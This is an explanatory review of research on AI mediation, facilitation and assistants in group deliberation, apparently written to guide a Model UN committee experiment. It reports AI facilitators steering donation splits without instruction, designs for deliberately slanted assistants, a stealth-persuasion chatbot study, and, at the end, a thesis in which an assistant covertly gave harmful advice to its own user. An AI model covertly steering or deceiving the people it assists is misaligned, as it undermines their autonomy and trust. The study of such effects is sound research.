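In 2024, Tessler and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Their study was an early and influential demonstration that AI could leave a group less divided.

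Each member of a group, usually five people, privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never spoke to each other. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated election and showed the group the most promising statements. The members ranked them and criticized the winning statement in writing, and the system produced revised versions for another vote.

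Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the percentage of members on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other. A group that splits four to one scores 80 minus 20, or 60 points. Across three sets of groups, the average score rose by about eight points. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is roughly equivalent to one such switch in every five groups. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

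The group agreement score records only which side people are on. If every member of a divided group moved from a strong opinion to a mild one on the same side, their positions would be closer together but the score would stay the same.

Another 75 groups provided a good comparison. Their members read and rated each other's opinions without seeing an AI statement, and their agreement did not change, so learning what the others thought was not enough. In a separate experiment, human mediators competed with the system to write the best statement. When the human's statement won, the members' views converged by a similar amount. Tessler and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, but it suggests that the convergence may come from mediation itself, whether the mediator is an AI or a person.

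They also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people, in which every group considered the same nine questions. On five, there was some evidence that opinions moved in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. A shared source would produce this pattern, but so would arguments that most people find convincing. The researchers checked whether groups tended to move in the direction the AI's statements leaned, and found no significant relationship (p = 0.15). This is mildly reassuring, but there could still be a weak relationship.

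In their reassessment, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain that "common ground" means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it. A mediator could therefore find common ground even if private positions don't converge. They also point out that the experiments used groups of no more than five, and that people who never deal with each other directly have little chance to build trust. They warn that in much larger groups, a system that aims for wide support might write short, bland statements.

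A bigger problem for negotiation is that the system depends on people reporting their opinions sincerely. The reassessment leaves open how to detect or discourage people who don't. A delegate who expects the mediator to look for a compromise has a reason to exaggerate, and such bluffing is common in bargaining. Tessler, Evans and colleagues consider using AI mediation to negotiate a multilateral text more speculative than its other uses, and suggest that it might handle only part of the process.

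If the assistant or the chair can see players' answers to a survey about their private positions, the players may treat the survey as another chance to bargain and distort the study's measurements. Only the researchers should see the answers, and the players should know this.

### AI agents as members of the group

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* reports that AI agents can strengthen or weaken agreement, depending on their share of the group. The agents took part as group members, and nobody had an AI assistant.

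Each session had 24 players and lasted 40 rounds. In every round, the software paired the players at random, and each partner wrote a sentence describing the same abstract shape. They then saw each other's sentences and a score for how similar they were. A higher score earned them more money. Human players knew a partner might be an AI, but not how many AI agents were playing.

The researchers measured agreement as the average similarity between all the players' final sentences.

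| Share of AI agents | People | AI agents | Final agreement | Change from no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 | +4.3% |

The researchers propose that a few agents adapt to the people and help them agree. With more agents, neither side fully adapts to the other, so the group agrees less. When agents greatly outnumber the people, the people adapt to them.

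The numbers of participants imply that each figure comes from only one independent group. The reported p-values for the first three changes are 0.001 or lower, but they can reflect only the variation within these groups, not how much a second group with the same share of agents would have differed.

The researchers ran three more groups, each with eight agents and 16 people. In one, they told the agents to imitate their partners more, and agreement was not significantly different from the 0.534 in the original group. In another, they told the agents to stick to their own wording, and agreement was about 10% lower. These results make it less likely that the original group was a fluke. But in the last group, whose agents ran on a smaller version of the model, agreement reached 0.725. The researchers think the smaller model was too inconsistent to draw people towards its descriptions. That is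 plausible, but with only one such group, the higher agreement could also be due to chance. A group made up of one-third agents is therefore not a reliable threshold at which AI starts to disrupt agreement.

In the recovery at 75%, people adopted the agents' way of describing the shape. The final descriptions in the group with three agents mostly compared the shape to something real, such as a sitting rabbit, while those in the group with 18 listed triangles and squares. In every main group where AI agents made up at least a third of the members, people moved further towards the agents' first descriptions than the agents moved towards people's.

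People in the 75% group also reported less agreement with the final description than people in the 12.5% group, although the sentences were almost as similar. A shared sentence, like an adopted resolution, may not show what people would have preferred, especially when they earn money for matching each other. Negotiators with conflicting briefs don't have such a simple reason to agree.

The closest equivalent in a committee would be a group in which AI delegates negotiate for some countries. The experiment doesn't show what happens when people consult an assistant and then speak for themselves. In committees where only some players have AI, its measure of who moved towards whom could still show whether players without AI move towards those who have it or the other way round.

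### Converging on a more extreme position

A group can converge and become more extreme at the same time. Suppose four delegates start at 6, 7, 8 and 9 on the grants scale and finish at 8, 9, 9 and 10. The average distance between pairs of delegates falls from about 1.7 to 1.0, while their average position rises from 7.5 to 9. Psychologists call this group polarisation because the group moves further in the direction it already favoured, even though its members move closer together. The average position can also change while the level of agreement stays the same. In an experiment on charity allocation, AI changed where the money went but not how far people agreed. Researchers should therefore report the average position alongside the distance.

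Which information an AI presents may affect polarisation. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues had 16 master's students discuss two Dutch climate policies in four groups of four. One policy would require homeowners to improve their buildings' energy performance, and the other would expand offshore wind power. Each group had two 15-minute text discussions, one with each of two AI facilitators. The facilitator posted a message every three minutes, and both facilitators drew on the same collection of documents for and against the policies.

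One facilitator summarised what the group agreed on and suggested a compromise. The other used profiles based on a survey of more than 12,000 people in the Netherlands to look for a missing point of view, then presented evidence for it. With the consensus-seeking facilitator, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already favoured. This was clearest in a group where three of the four members had opposed the policy from the start. With the facilitator that raised missing views, most groups became more moderate.

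This makes sense, because a summary of what a one-sided group already agrees on may give its members more reasons to agree. But four groups are far too few to establish it, and Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not conclusive. They also had no groups without AI. Like-minded people often become more extreme when they talk to each other, so the two groups might have done the same without a facilitator. The groups' average starting positions also weren't balanced between the two facilitators, and a group that starts near the end of the scale has more room to become moderate than to become more extreme.

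A committee whose role briefs conflict is less likely to polarise as a whole, but blocs within it might still polarise. If Avara and Belsund prepare together with an assistant that looks for common ground, they could arrive with a stronger demand for grants than either would have made alone. Measuring distance only within their bloc would show convergence, even though they had moved further from Corland.

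## Measuring whether distinct negotiating positions are lost

A position can be lost before the negotiators meet. Suppose Belsund's player would have thought of an insurance pool, but asks a chatbot for ideas first and arrives with a plan for grants. The committee may then never hear about the insurance pool. A survey of private positions could easily miss this loss, because players can't report an idea that never occurred to them.

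Model UN delegates often prepare with similar tools. AI for Education's *Help With Model UN/Model Congress Drafts Using an AI Chatbot* gives students a prompt for the "possible solutions" part of a position paper, and they fill in the topic and their country. Conference rules often allow this kind of use. Berkeley Model United Nations' *Official AI Policy*, like the SSUNS policy, bans AI-written text in position papers but allows delegates to brainstorm with AI.

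### More proposals in each committee, fewer overall

Suppose four committees negotiate over the flood-defence fund without AI, and four others negotiate with the same role briefs and an assistant.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct proposals in each committee | 6 | 8 |
| Distinct proposals in all four committees together | 18 | 10 |
| Number of committees in which the average proposal appears | 1.3 | 3.2 |

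Without AI, the committees make 24 proposals between them, counting each proposal once per committee, and 18 of these are distinct. With AI, they make 32, but only 10 are distinct. The committees with AI discuss much the same ideas as one another, but an observer who saw only one of them would conclude that the assistant had made the delegates more inventive.

A committee can adopt only what its own members propose, so a chair concerned with only one negotiation might reasonably prefer eight proposals to six. The fall from 18 to 10 is more of a concern for an organisation that learns from many negotiations, or if many governments consult the same model. The loss would matter less if the missing proposals were unworkable, so researchers should also check how many of them fitted the role briefs.

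Ecologists distinguish between the number of species in one pond and the number in a whole region. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda, et al., 2026) applies the same distinction to language models, measuring the variety of each model's answers separately from the variety of all the models' answers together.

When people move between groups, the variety of views within groups can also increase with little change in the variety overall. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, groups whose members exchanged more positively worded messages tended to contain a wider mix of views afterwards, but this was mostly because people had changed groups, and few new views appeared overall.

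A fair comparison needs the same number of committees in each condition, because the combined total grows with every committee added. Each condition has only one combined total, so researchers can test the difference by randomly reassigning the committees' condition labels and counting how often a gap as large as 18 against 10 appears. Eight committees can split into two groups of four in only 70 ways, and swapping the two groups' labels gives an equally large gap, so the smallest possible p-value is 2 in 70, or about 0.03. Ten committees per condition allow 184,756 splits, so much smaller p-values are possible.

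### Coding and counting proposals

Counting proposals is difficult because researchers must decide when two proposals are the same. A researcher who groups donor-funded and member-funded insurance pools together as "insurance" will count fewer proposals than one who separates them. It helps to write the rules for grouping proposals during the pilot and to report two counts, one of broad methods and one of detailed proposals.

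The people who apply these rules, called coders, shouldn't know which committees had AI. Two of them can sort the same proposals independently, in random order, and report how often they agreed. Removing labels may not be enough to hide which committees had AI, because coders may recognise AI-written prose. Somebody else can first reduce each paper or speech to a plain list of proposals, such as "a UN agency lends the money", so that the coders never see the original wording.

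A committee that talks more will usually make more proposals. *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class* (Wang, Modi Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 759 MBA students prepared for some of their classes with a voice-based AI discussion partner. After using it twice, students made about 31% more voluntary contributions in each later class. The experiment mainly measured how often students spoke, so they may have made more varied points or just made the usual ones more often. In a committee study, researchers could therefore compare the number of distinct proposals in equal-sized random samples of speeches, as well as in the whole debate.

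A simple count also gives a proposal with one supporter the same weight as a proposal that nearly everyone makes. The effective number of proposals corrects for this:

effective number = e^(−Σ p × ln p)

Here p is the share of delegates who make each proposal, if each delegate makes one, and the sum covers all the proposals. If 20 delegates split evenly between grants, loans, insurance and a building programme, the effective number is 4. If 17 propose grants and one delegate proposes each of the other three methods, the effective number falls to about 1.8, although the simple count is still four.

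Schaeffer and colleagues applied this measure to 750 metaphors about time from 15 language models. The answers contained 37 different comparisons, but about 80% of the answers included a river. The effective number was 6.2 for all the answers and only 1.9 without those that offered several metaphors to choose from. Delegates could inflate a count in the same way by pasting in an assistant's list of ten options, so it makes sense to count only the proposals they go on to argue for.

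For a number such as the size of the fund, the spread matters as well. Four opening bids of $49, $50, $51 and $52 billion are all distinct but are almost the same position. The average gap between pairs, used earlier for private positions, can also measure the spread of public bids.

### Text similarity and its faults

Software can compare thousands of position papers much faster than human coders. The usual method is to turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers produced by a language model so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers then calculate the cosine similarity of each pair:

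similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The a's and b's are the numbers in the two lists, and a list's length is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. A score of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction, and a score near 0 usually means the texts have little in common.

Two texts can have a lot in common and still disagree. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) tests how well software finds arguments for a requested side. It classes arguments on the same claim but the opposite side as "hard negatives", meaning wrong answers that are difficult to rule out. A committee in which everyone writes about one flood fund produces many pairs of texts that share a subject but take opposite sides.

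Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much of the similarity comes from answering the same question. Pairs of answers to unrelated prompts typically had a similarity of about 0.11. Pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8, a level that earlier research treated as a sign of strong convergence.

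A shared AI style could raise the scores further, even if the players disagree as much as before. Suppose Corland's player writes, "Countries that borrow should pay the money back," and Avara's writes, "After a flood we have nothing left to repay you with." Both then ask an assistant to improve their drafts. Corland is now "committed to a resilient and inclusive flood-defence framework financed through loans", and Avara's new draft uses the same wording, with "grants" in place of "loans".

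The size of this effect in practice is unclear. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to different prompts, pairs from the same model scored 0.111 and pairs from different models scored 0.109, so a model's style hardly mattered in that comparison. They could not tell whether style matters more when the topic is the same, because they had no comparable human answers.

Researchers can measure how much style affects similarity by asking the assistant to polish the papers from the no-AI committees without changing any proposals. Suppose the papers' average similarity is 0.62 before polishing and 0.74 afterwards, and papers from the AI committees average 0.77. Style could then account for 0.12 of the 0.15 difference. Coders would need to check that the polishing had not changed the proposals.

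Another remedy is to compute similarity from the plain lists of proposals instead of the original papers. If a language model writes the lists, people should check a sample, since the model might leave out an unusual detail. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that models tend to favour text that resembles their own, which is a problem if a model judges similarity directly.

Text measures can also suggest more variety than there is. Schaeffer and colleagues asked the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Across all the models, one measure of how many directions the embeddings spread in rose from 44 to 120, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The most common idea became less dominant, but more answers were also too unclear to classify. In a committee study, embeddings are therefore best used to supplement human coding, after researchers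 check a sample of the embedding scores against human judgements.

### Measuring role fidelity

Stance diversity is valuable only if players' positions reflect the parties they represent. If Corland's player forgets the brief and demands a $200 billion fund, the committee gains a distinct position, but nobody is representing Corland.

Researchers can measure role fidelity by turning each player's brief into a checklist before the study starts. Coders then mark each relevant statement the player makes as consistent with the brief, in conflict with it, or not covered by it. If the brief covers 20 of a player's statements and 17 are consistent with it, the player's role fidelity is 85%.

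This score doesn't detect when players represent a party badly by leaving things out. Suppose Corland's brief lists five priorities, and an assistant encourages the player to concentrate on the two that the other countries will like. Everything the player says may be consistent with the brief, even if the player never raises the other three priorities. Coders should also record how many of the priorities in their brief each player raised.

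No brief fully describes a real country's position, so researchers need an outside standard for comparison. *The Security Council in Its Entirety* (2025) presents a dataset of more than 100,000 Security Council speeches from 1946 to 2024, which coders could search for a government's past statements. But governments change their policies, and public speeches rarely reveal what a country would accept in private.

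### Position papers by students and ChatGPT

De Maio and colleagues' study is the closest Model UN research to this question, although it measured the quality of position papers, not their variety. They took 100 student papers, half of them award winners, from the 2023 National Model UN conference in New York, sampling committees roughly in proportion to their size. For each paper, ChatGPT wrote another for the same country, committee and topics, using seven prompts based on the committee's background guide and instructions for position papers.

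Trained research assistants graded all 200 papers without being told who wrote them. They gave up to four points for each of nine criteria, several of which concern role fidelity.

| | Students without an award | ChatGPT | Award-winning students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total out of 36 | 19.0 | 22.9 | 26.3 |
| Writing | 1.88 | 2.50 | 2.58 |
| Consistency with international constraints | 2.54 | 2.95 | 3.30 |
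| Consistency with domestic constraints | 2.12 | 2.27 | 2.96 |
| Creativity | 1.92 | 2.28 | 2.76 |

ChatGPT wrote almost as well as the award winners, but its papers were much less consistent with each country's domestic constraints. Two papers on Ghana show how this could erode distinct positions. The award-winning student supported the African free trade area and proposed using particular UN human rights indicators. ChatGPT's paper called for a "comprehensive approach" to the same subject, which almost any African government could have endorsed.

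De Maio and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's papers scored higher than the students' overall, but the averages were close (22.90 and 22.65), and the student average depends heavily on the share of award-winning papers in the sample. If only one paper in ten had won an award, it would have been about 19.7. The grading was also not completely blind, because graders reported that they could often recognise student papers without an award by their mistakes or unusual format.

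The creativity score doesn't measure how much the papers differ from one another. Graders scored each paper separately, so a hundred papers with the same clever idea could all earn full marks.

De Maio and colleagues made their data public, but it probably can't be used to reanalyze how varied the papers are. *Human vs. Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, Oblak and colleagues, 2026), a student project that reused the dataset, lists its columns as the committee, country, type of author, nine scores and total. These are enough to study quality and role fidelity. For example, the project found that 35 of the 100 ChatGPT papers scored below the average for students without an award. But no column contains the papers' text, so researchers would have to request it from De Maio and colleagues unless it is in a separate file.

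Coders with access to the texts could check whether ChatGPT's papers for each committee proposed fewer distinct solutions than the students' papers did. This would be a modest test, since 100 pairs across 18 committees averages fewer than six pairs per committee. One research team also wrote all the prompts, whereas real delegates would write their own and might get more varied answers.

### A different model for each delegation

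If delegates lose variety by sharing one model, giving each delegation a different model may not be enough to restore it. The best-known reason for doubt comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real chatbot conversations and analysed 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered every request 50 times.

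According to KQED's *The AI 'Hivemind'*, the project began in 2024, when Bruce Maxwell, a lecturer at Northeastern University, noticed that exam answers from students around the country used strikingly similar phrases, although the students probably hadn't collaborated. He told a former student, Liwei Jiang, who decided to test the AI models themselves.

For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers to that request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Some models produced the same sentence. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may not give real diversity if their training overlaps.

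The criticisms by Schaeffer and colleagues apply to these figures. The average similarity of 0.71 between two models is about what they found between different ideas given in answer to the same prompt. The study also had no human answers for comparison, and people compare time to a river too. Some convergence remains, however, since pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs that expressed different ideas.

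Jiang and colleagues also gave every model the same request. Delegates would include different role briefs in their requests, which should make the answers differ more. Distinct positions are most at risk of being lost on issues the briefs don't cover. Avara's and Corland's assistants will probably disagree about grants, because their briefs conflict on that issue, but both may suggest the same working group with the same annual review.

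Giving each delegation a different model may therefore help somewhat, but four models won't necessarily bring four independent points of view. Simulated players have a similar problem, since groups of language models start with about a third of the diversity of human groups, according to *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026). Varying the instructions may be easier. The models' answers already included the alternatives to the river, and Schaeffer and colleagues made them more common just by changing the prompt.

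A committee study would include the human comparison that Jiang and colleagues lacked, as long as the no-AI committees didn't use AI. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them and didn't use the results.

### AI that adds missing arguments

An assistant can also be built to widen a discussion. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) tested such a bot in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*. They surveyed 66 experts to compile a list of arguments for and against using AI in healthcare. Groups of four or five people then discussed the topic for ten minutes. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot compared the conversation with the list, picked a missing argument at random and asked whether the group had considered it.

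In the second of two experiments, with 2,611 people, groups without the bot mentioned an average of 15.4 distinct arguments. Groups mentioned 17.4 when the bot appeared as a moderator and 16.6 when it appeared as an AI moderator. When the bot appeared as an ordinary participant, with or without an AI label, its effect was small enough that it could be due to chance. People may pay more attention to moderators, but the moderators' messages were also highlighted in orange, which could explain the difference.

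This is good evidence that AI can increase variety within a group, but it has limits. Vuk and colleagues counted only arguments from the list that the bot used, so they would have missed any original argument that the bot displaced. Every group's bot drew on that same list, so the groups could have become more alike, as in the invented example with 8 proposals per committee and 10 overall. The averages would not show this because they describe single groups. People in most of the bot conditions also rated the discussion as less representative of different perspectives, even though it contained more arguments.

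Mentioning an argument is also easier than defending a position. Corland's player, for example, might mention the bot's point about grants only to reject it. So in a committee, researchers should record whether any party adopts a proposal that the AI introduces.

Another approach helps people express views they already hold. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI devil's advocate for groups in which members hesitate to contradict the majority. A member privately sends an objection to the AI, which rewords it and posts it to the group as its own view, so nobody else knows who raised it. If nobody has sent an objection, the AI writes its own counterargument. It speaks after about eight messages from people.

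This could help a small country raise a proposal that its bloc would dislike. But the paper doesn't test the system on groups, so there is no evidence yet that it works. The system also uses embeddings to avoid repeating itself, so it might discard a new objection that resembles an old one. Researchers who used it would need to log the private messages.

The strongest evidence that ordinary AI access need not reduce variety comes from a trial at Bocconi University in Italy, reported in *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 1,053 first-year students had 45 minutes to recommend ways of getting alumni to notice and use the university's shop. Each class received access to ChatGPT (GPT-4o), a short training game in causal reasoning, both or neither. The game taught students to explain why an idea should work and when it might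 fail.

ChatGPT raised the students' scores by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, from about 2.09 for students with neither ChatGPT nor reasoning training. It also increased the number of ideas in each recommendation by more than half a standard deviation, but had no clear effect on how much a student's main idea differed from other students' ideas. The reasoning training increased that difference, with or without ChatGPT. The training didn't improve scores, partly because the graders tended to mark down unusual answers.

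The lack of a clear effect is reassuring, but the trial could have missed a moderate loss of variety. It had only 13 classes, three or four in each condition. The measure also compared each student's main idea with those of all the other participants, only about half of whom had ChatGPT. If the ideas of students with ChatGPT had moved closer to each other, only about half of the change would have shown up. A committee study can avoid this problem by comparing each committee only with others in the same condition, AI or no AI.

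Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, but bias is a smaller concern because the result favours reasoning training over ChatGPT. The students also shared one goal and represented no party. The trial still suggests a useful extra condition for a committee study, in which players practise explaining why their proposals would work before they use the assistant.

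## Testing whether the AI steers the outcome

Committees with AI can agree as often and make as many proposals as committees without it, but still adopt different texts. To detect this, researchers have to compare the direction of the outcomes. One of the few experiments to do this with live groups had people divide money among charities.

### Dividing $7,200 among nine charities

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) had 879 participants in groups of three decide how to split a real donation of $7,200 among nine charities. Each group completed three rounds, each with three of the charities. In each round, members privately chose a split, discussed it in a text chat for five minutes and then privately chose again. Groups that agreed more had more influence over the final donation.

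In the first study, an AI facilitator joined every discussion. Each of the 68 groups tried facilitators running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. The second study had 225 groups and used only Gemini. Each group had one round without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised the discussion, and one with a facilitator that stepped in when it noticed a problem, such as a silent member or a quick agreement with no reasons given.

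The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement. On a scale from 0 to 100, average agreement in the second study rose by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summarising one and 26.4 with the problem-spotting one. There was little room for improvement, because at least half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in complete agreement.

However, the Global Fund for Women's share of its round was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-spotting facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. If every group had counted equally, these shifts would have cost the charity about $65. It received $838, slightly more than an equal ninth of the total.

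Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but it did not even out how many messages each member sent. Participants' average rating of how well the others had heard and understood them was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind. Parisi and colleagues warn that people trusted the process more in the same conditions where the AI steered them. The evidence for greater trust is weaker than the evidence that people liked the facilitators, because no survey question was directly about trust.

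### How reliable is the shift?

Parisi and colleagues describe the steering analysis as exploratory. The second study had nine charities and two facilitators, which allowed 18 comparisons with the rounds that had no facilitator. If the facilitators had no effect, about one of these comparisons, on average, would still be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

The result for the Global Fund for Women is stronger, with a reported p-value below 0.001. It passes a strict correction for 18 comparisons, which requires a p-value below about 0.003. But Parisi and colleagues don't state whether their test counted each person or each group as one observation. Members of the same group usually ended up with nearly the same split. If the test counted people and the correlation within groups was 0.8, accounting for that correlation would raise a p-value of 0.001 to about 0.04, and the result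 would no longer pass.

The two shifts also support each other less than they seem to, because both are measured against the same rounds without a facilitator. If those groups were unusually generous to the Global Fund for Women, both facilitators would appear to have reduced its share. The comparison uses only the final splits, but the researchers also recorded each person's split before the discussion, so they could check whether the groups already differed at that point.

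The second study was smaller than planned. The researchers calculated that it needed 264 groups for an 80% chance of detecting a small change in agreement. They recruited enough people for 265, but excluded a whole group whenever a member dropped out, which left 225 groups and lowered the chance to about 73%. The first study needed 86 groups and finished with 68. These calculations covered only agreement. For the steering test, each charity came up in only about 75 groups per condition.

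Parisi and colleagues also report that Gemini raised donations to an animal welfare charity in the first study. That study had no rounds without a facilitator, so the human baseline must have come from different groups in the second study, which makes this result less convincing than the one for the Global Fund for Women. The next step would be to repeat the experiment and name both charities in advance.

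The transcripts suggest how a facilitator could shift money without trying to. In one group, a member suggested giving 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to a charity for orphans. Another member had split the money evenly between the animal charities, but offered to change. Gemini repeated the 50/50 split, asked the members one by one whether they accepted it, and announced a consensus less than three minutes into the discussion. All three members preferred the animal charities, so they might have agreed on the same split anyway.

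GPT-5 mini was more direct in another group, where it offered three splits before anyone had proposed one. A participant replied "option b". The instructions in the first study didn't forbid this, but those in the second told both facilitators not to introduce their own ideas. If the shift in the second study was real, it probably came from what the facilitators repeated or asked about.

### Slanting the assistant on purpose

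A better test is to give different committees assistants with different instructions. Suppose the flood-defence committees have to decide how to split the fund between grants and loans. The researchers tell one assistant to favour grants and another to favour loans. A third has no instruction to favour either, and the remaining committees have no assistant.

| Assistant | Average share paid as grants |
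|---|---|
| Slanted towards grants | 58% |
| Slanted towards loans | 46% |
| Neutral instructions | 55% |
| None | 50% |

Results with the two slanted assistants differ by 12 percentage points (58 minus 46). This difference is the committees' steerability, or how far someone who controls the assistant's instructions can move the outcome. Results with the neutral assistant and with no assistant differ by 5 points (55 minus 50). This difference is the assistant's default lean, or how it shifts outcomes without being told to.

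Leaving out any of the four conditions could mislead the researchers. If they dropped the loans condition, they would see only that the slant towards grants added 3 points to the neutral result, and might conclude that instructions hardly matter. Without the committees that had no assistant, they could not detect the default lean, because 55% would look like the natural outcome.

Comparing two opposite slants also makes the effect easier to detect. If both slants are equally strong, the gap between them is twice the gap between either one and a neutral assistant, so the researchers need only about a quarter as many committees per condition.

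Detecting a default lean takes more committees than detecting steerability. Suppose the share paid as grants has a standard deviation of 10 points across committees. With 20 committees per condition, the margin of error on a difference is about 6 points, small enough to detect the 12-point steerability but not the 5-point lean. With 63 per condition, the margin falls to about 3.5 points. If the researchers then found no default lean but the same steerability, they could say that the assistant probably moved the outcome by less than 3.5 points by default, while a deliberate slant moved it by 12.

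The 5 points may not all come from the model's preferences. Perhaps the facts in the scenario favour grants, and anyone who studied them carefully would move that way. An active comparison can test this by giving committees a briefing pack and no AI. If those committees average 54%, only 1 of the 5 points is specific to the assistant.

An average can also hide steering that has no fixed direction. Suppose an assistant always gives extra weight to the most extreme bid, as Gemini may have done in the charity discussions. In one committee, somebody demands 90% grants and the assistant helps move the outcome from 50% to 60%. In another, somebody demands 10% and the outcome falls from 50% to 40%. The default lean is zero, although the assistant has moved both outcomes by 10 points. Researchers should therefore also check whether outcomes vary more and follow the most extreme opening bid more closely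 with AI than without it.

The two slanted assistants should have identical instructions except for the words that name the favoured outcome. For example, the field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) used one template to instruct a chatbot to argue for or against universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Even with matching instructions, the chatbot brought up the policy in an average of 3.0 conversations per person when arguing for it and 1.8 when arguing against it, because arguments in favour were easier to work in naturally.

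If the same happened in the flood-fund committees, grants might seem more persuasive only because the assistant mentioned them more often. Researchers should test both instructions in a pilot and count how often each assistant argues for the option it favors. They should also record how often players reject the advice, since this "human filter" could make a strongly slanted assistant look harmless.

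### Recording the model's preference in advance

Evidence of a default lean is much more convincing if the researchers predict the lean's direction before the committees meet. They then need only one comparison, whereas the charity study had 18. To make the prediction, they need to know what the model recommends when it has a free choice.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tests this for foreign policy. Experts wrote 400 short scenarios about military escalation, intervention in other countries, international cooperation and alliances. In one, a state considers rejecting a trade deal on cars because its unions fear job losses. The model chooses between two or three responses on behalf of a country. The researchers put different countries into the same scenarios to produce 66,473 questions in total.

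The test covered seven models from 2024, and all of them recommended cooperation to each of the five main countries more than 75% of the time. The models differed more on the use of force. When they could also recommend a threat or no force, Llama 3.1 8B recommended using force 26 percentage points more often than the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

The advice also depended on which country received it. In scenarios with two options, three of the models recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. These differences remained when the researchers used only the scenarios that all five countries shared. A later version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026), covers eight models. All eight recommended more escalation to the United States, the United Kingdom and France than to China, according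 to *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, a summary by CSIS, a Washington think tank involved in the benchmark.

This pattern could steer the outcome in a committee that uses real countries. If an assistant tells some delegates to stand firm and others to back down, the outcome will shift towards the countries that got the tougher advice, even if the assistant has no view on the policy being negotiated.

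The results for particular models are out of date, and Jensen and colleagues tested the models only in English. A more lasting lesson is that a model's apparent preference depends on the options it is given. Gemini 1.5 often recommended force when the only alternative was no force, but usually chose a threat when that was available. Similarly, an assistant that prefers grants to loans might prefer an insurance pool to both if that were offered.

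Other researchers have had models vote on UN resolutions, which is closer to Model UN. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) had four models vote on 5,555 resolutions that had divided the General Assembly. GPT-5 supported nearly all of them and Gemini supported most, while Claude Sonnet often abstained and DeepSeek voted against more resolutions than the other models did. All four agreed with the United States less than with any other country. The models often endorsed broad principles, such as arms control, that the United States had rejected as part of a larger package.

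*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports large differences between models. It compares their votes with those of 200 real delegations. Gemini's odds of agreeing with a delegation were 3.6 times DeepSeek's.

GPT-5's votes may partly reflect a tendency to support texts that sound respectable. Researchers could check this by rewriting some resolutions to propose the opposite. If the model supports both versions, its vote doesn't reveal much about its policy preferences. This tendency could still affect a committee's decisions, because the assistant might encourage delegates to support whichever draft reached them first.

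*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* advises policymakers to test models on the decisions those models will take part in. For the flood-fund study, the researchers should give the assistant the actual scenario and ask it to choose between grants and loans, perhaps 100 times, listing each option first in half of the runs. They should do this without a role brief, then repeat the full set of runs with each country's brief, using the model version and settings planned for the study. If the assistant chooses grants in 80 of the 100 runs without a brief, they can register the prediction that the neutral assistant will raise the share paid as grants.

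The prediction may well be wrong. An assistant that prefers grants when asked might follow Corland's brief perfectly and argue for loans, and one with no preference might still shift the outcome through what it repeats. Either result would help show how much we can learn about a model's effect on a committee from a quick test of the model alone.

### Would players notice?

In a master's thesis at the University of Groningen, *Agentic AI and its Roles in Corporate Negotiations*, Voo (2025) tested an assistant that worked against its own user. The 43 participants role-played a corporate negotiation. Some negotiated directly with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Others negotiated in pairs, where one person had a helpful AI assistant and the other unknowingly had one that gave harmful advice.

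The undermining assistant made people who asked it for advice less successful in the negotiation. They "consistently" failed to detect the deception according to the abstract, but "often" according to the introduction, so a few may have noticed.

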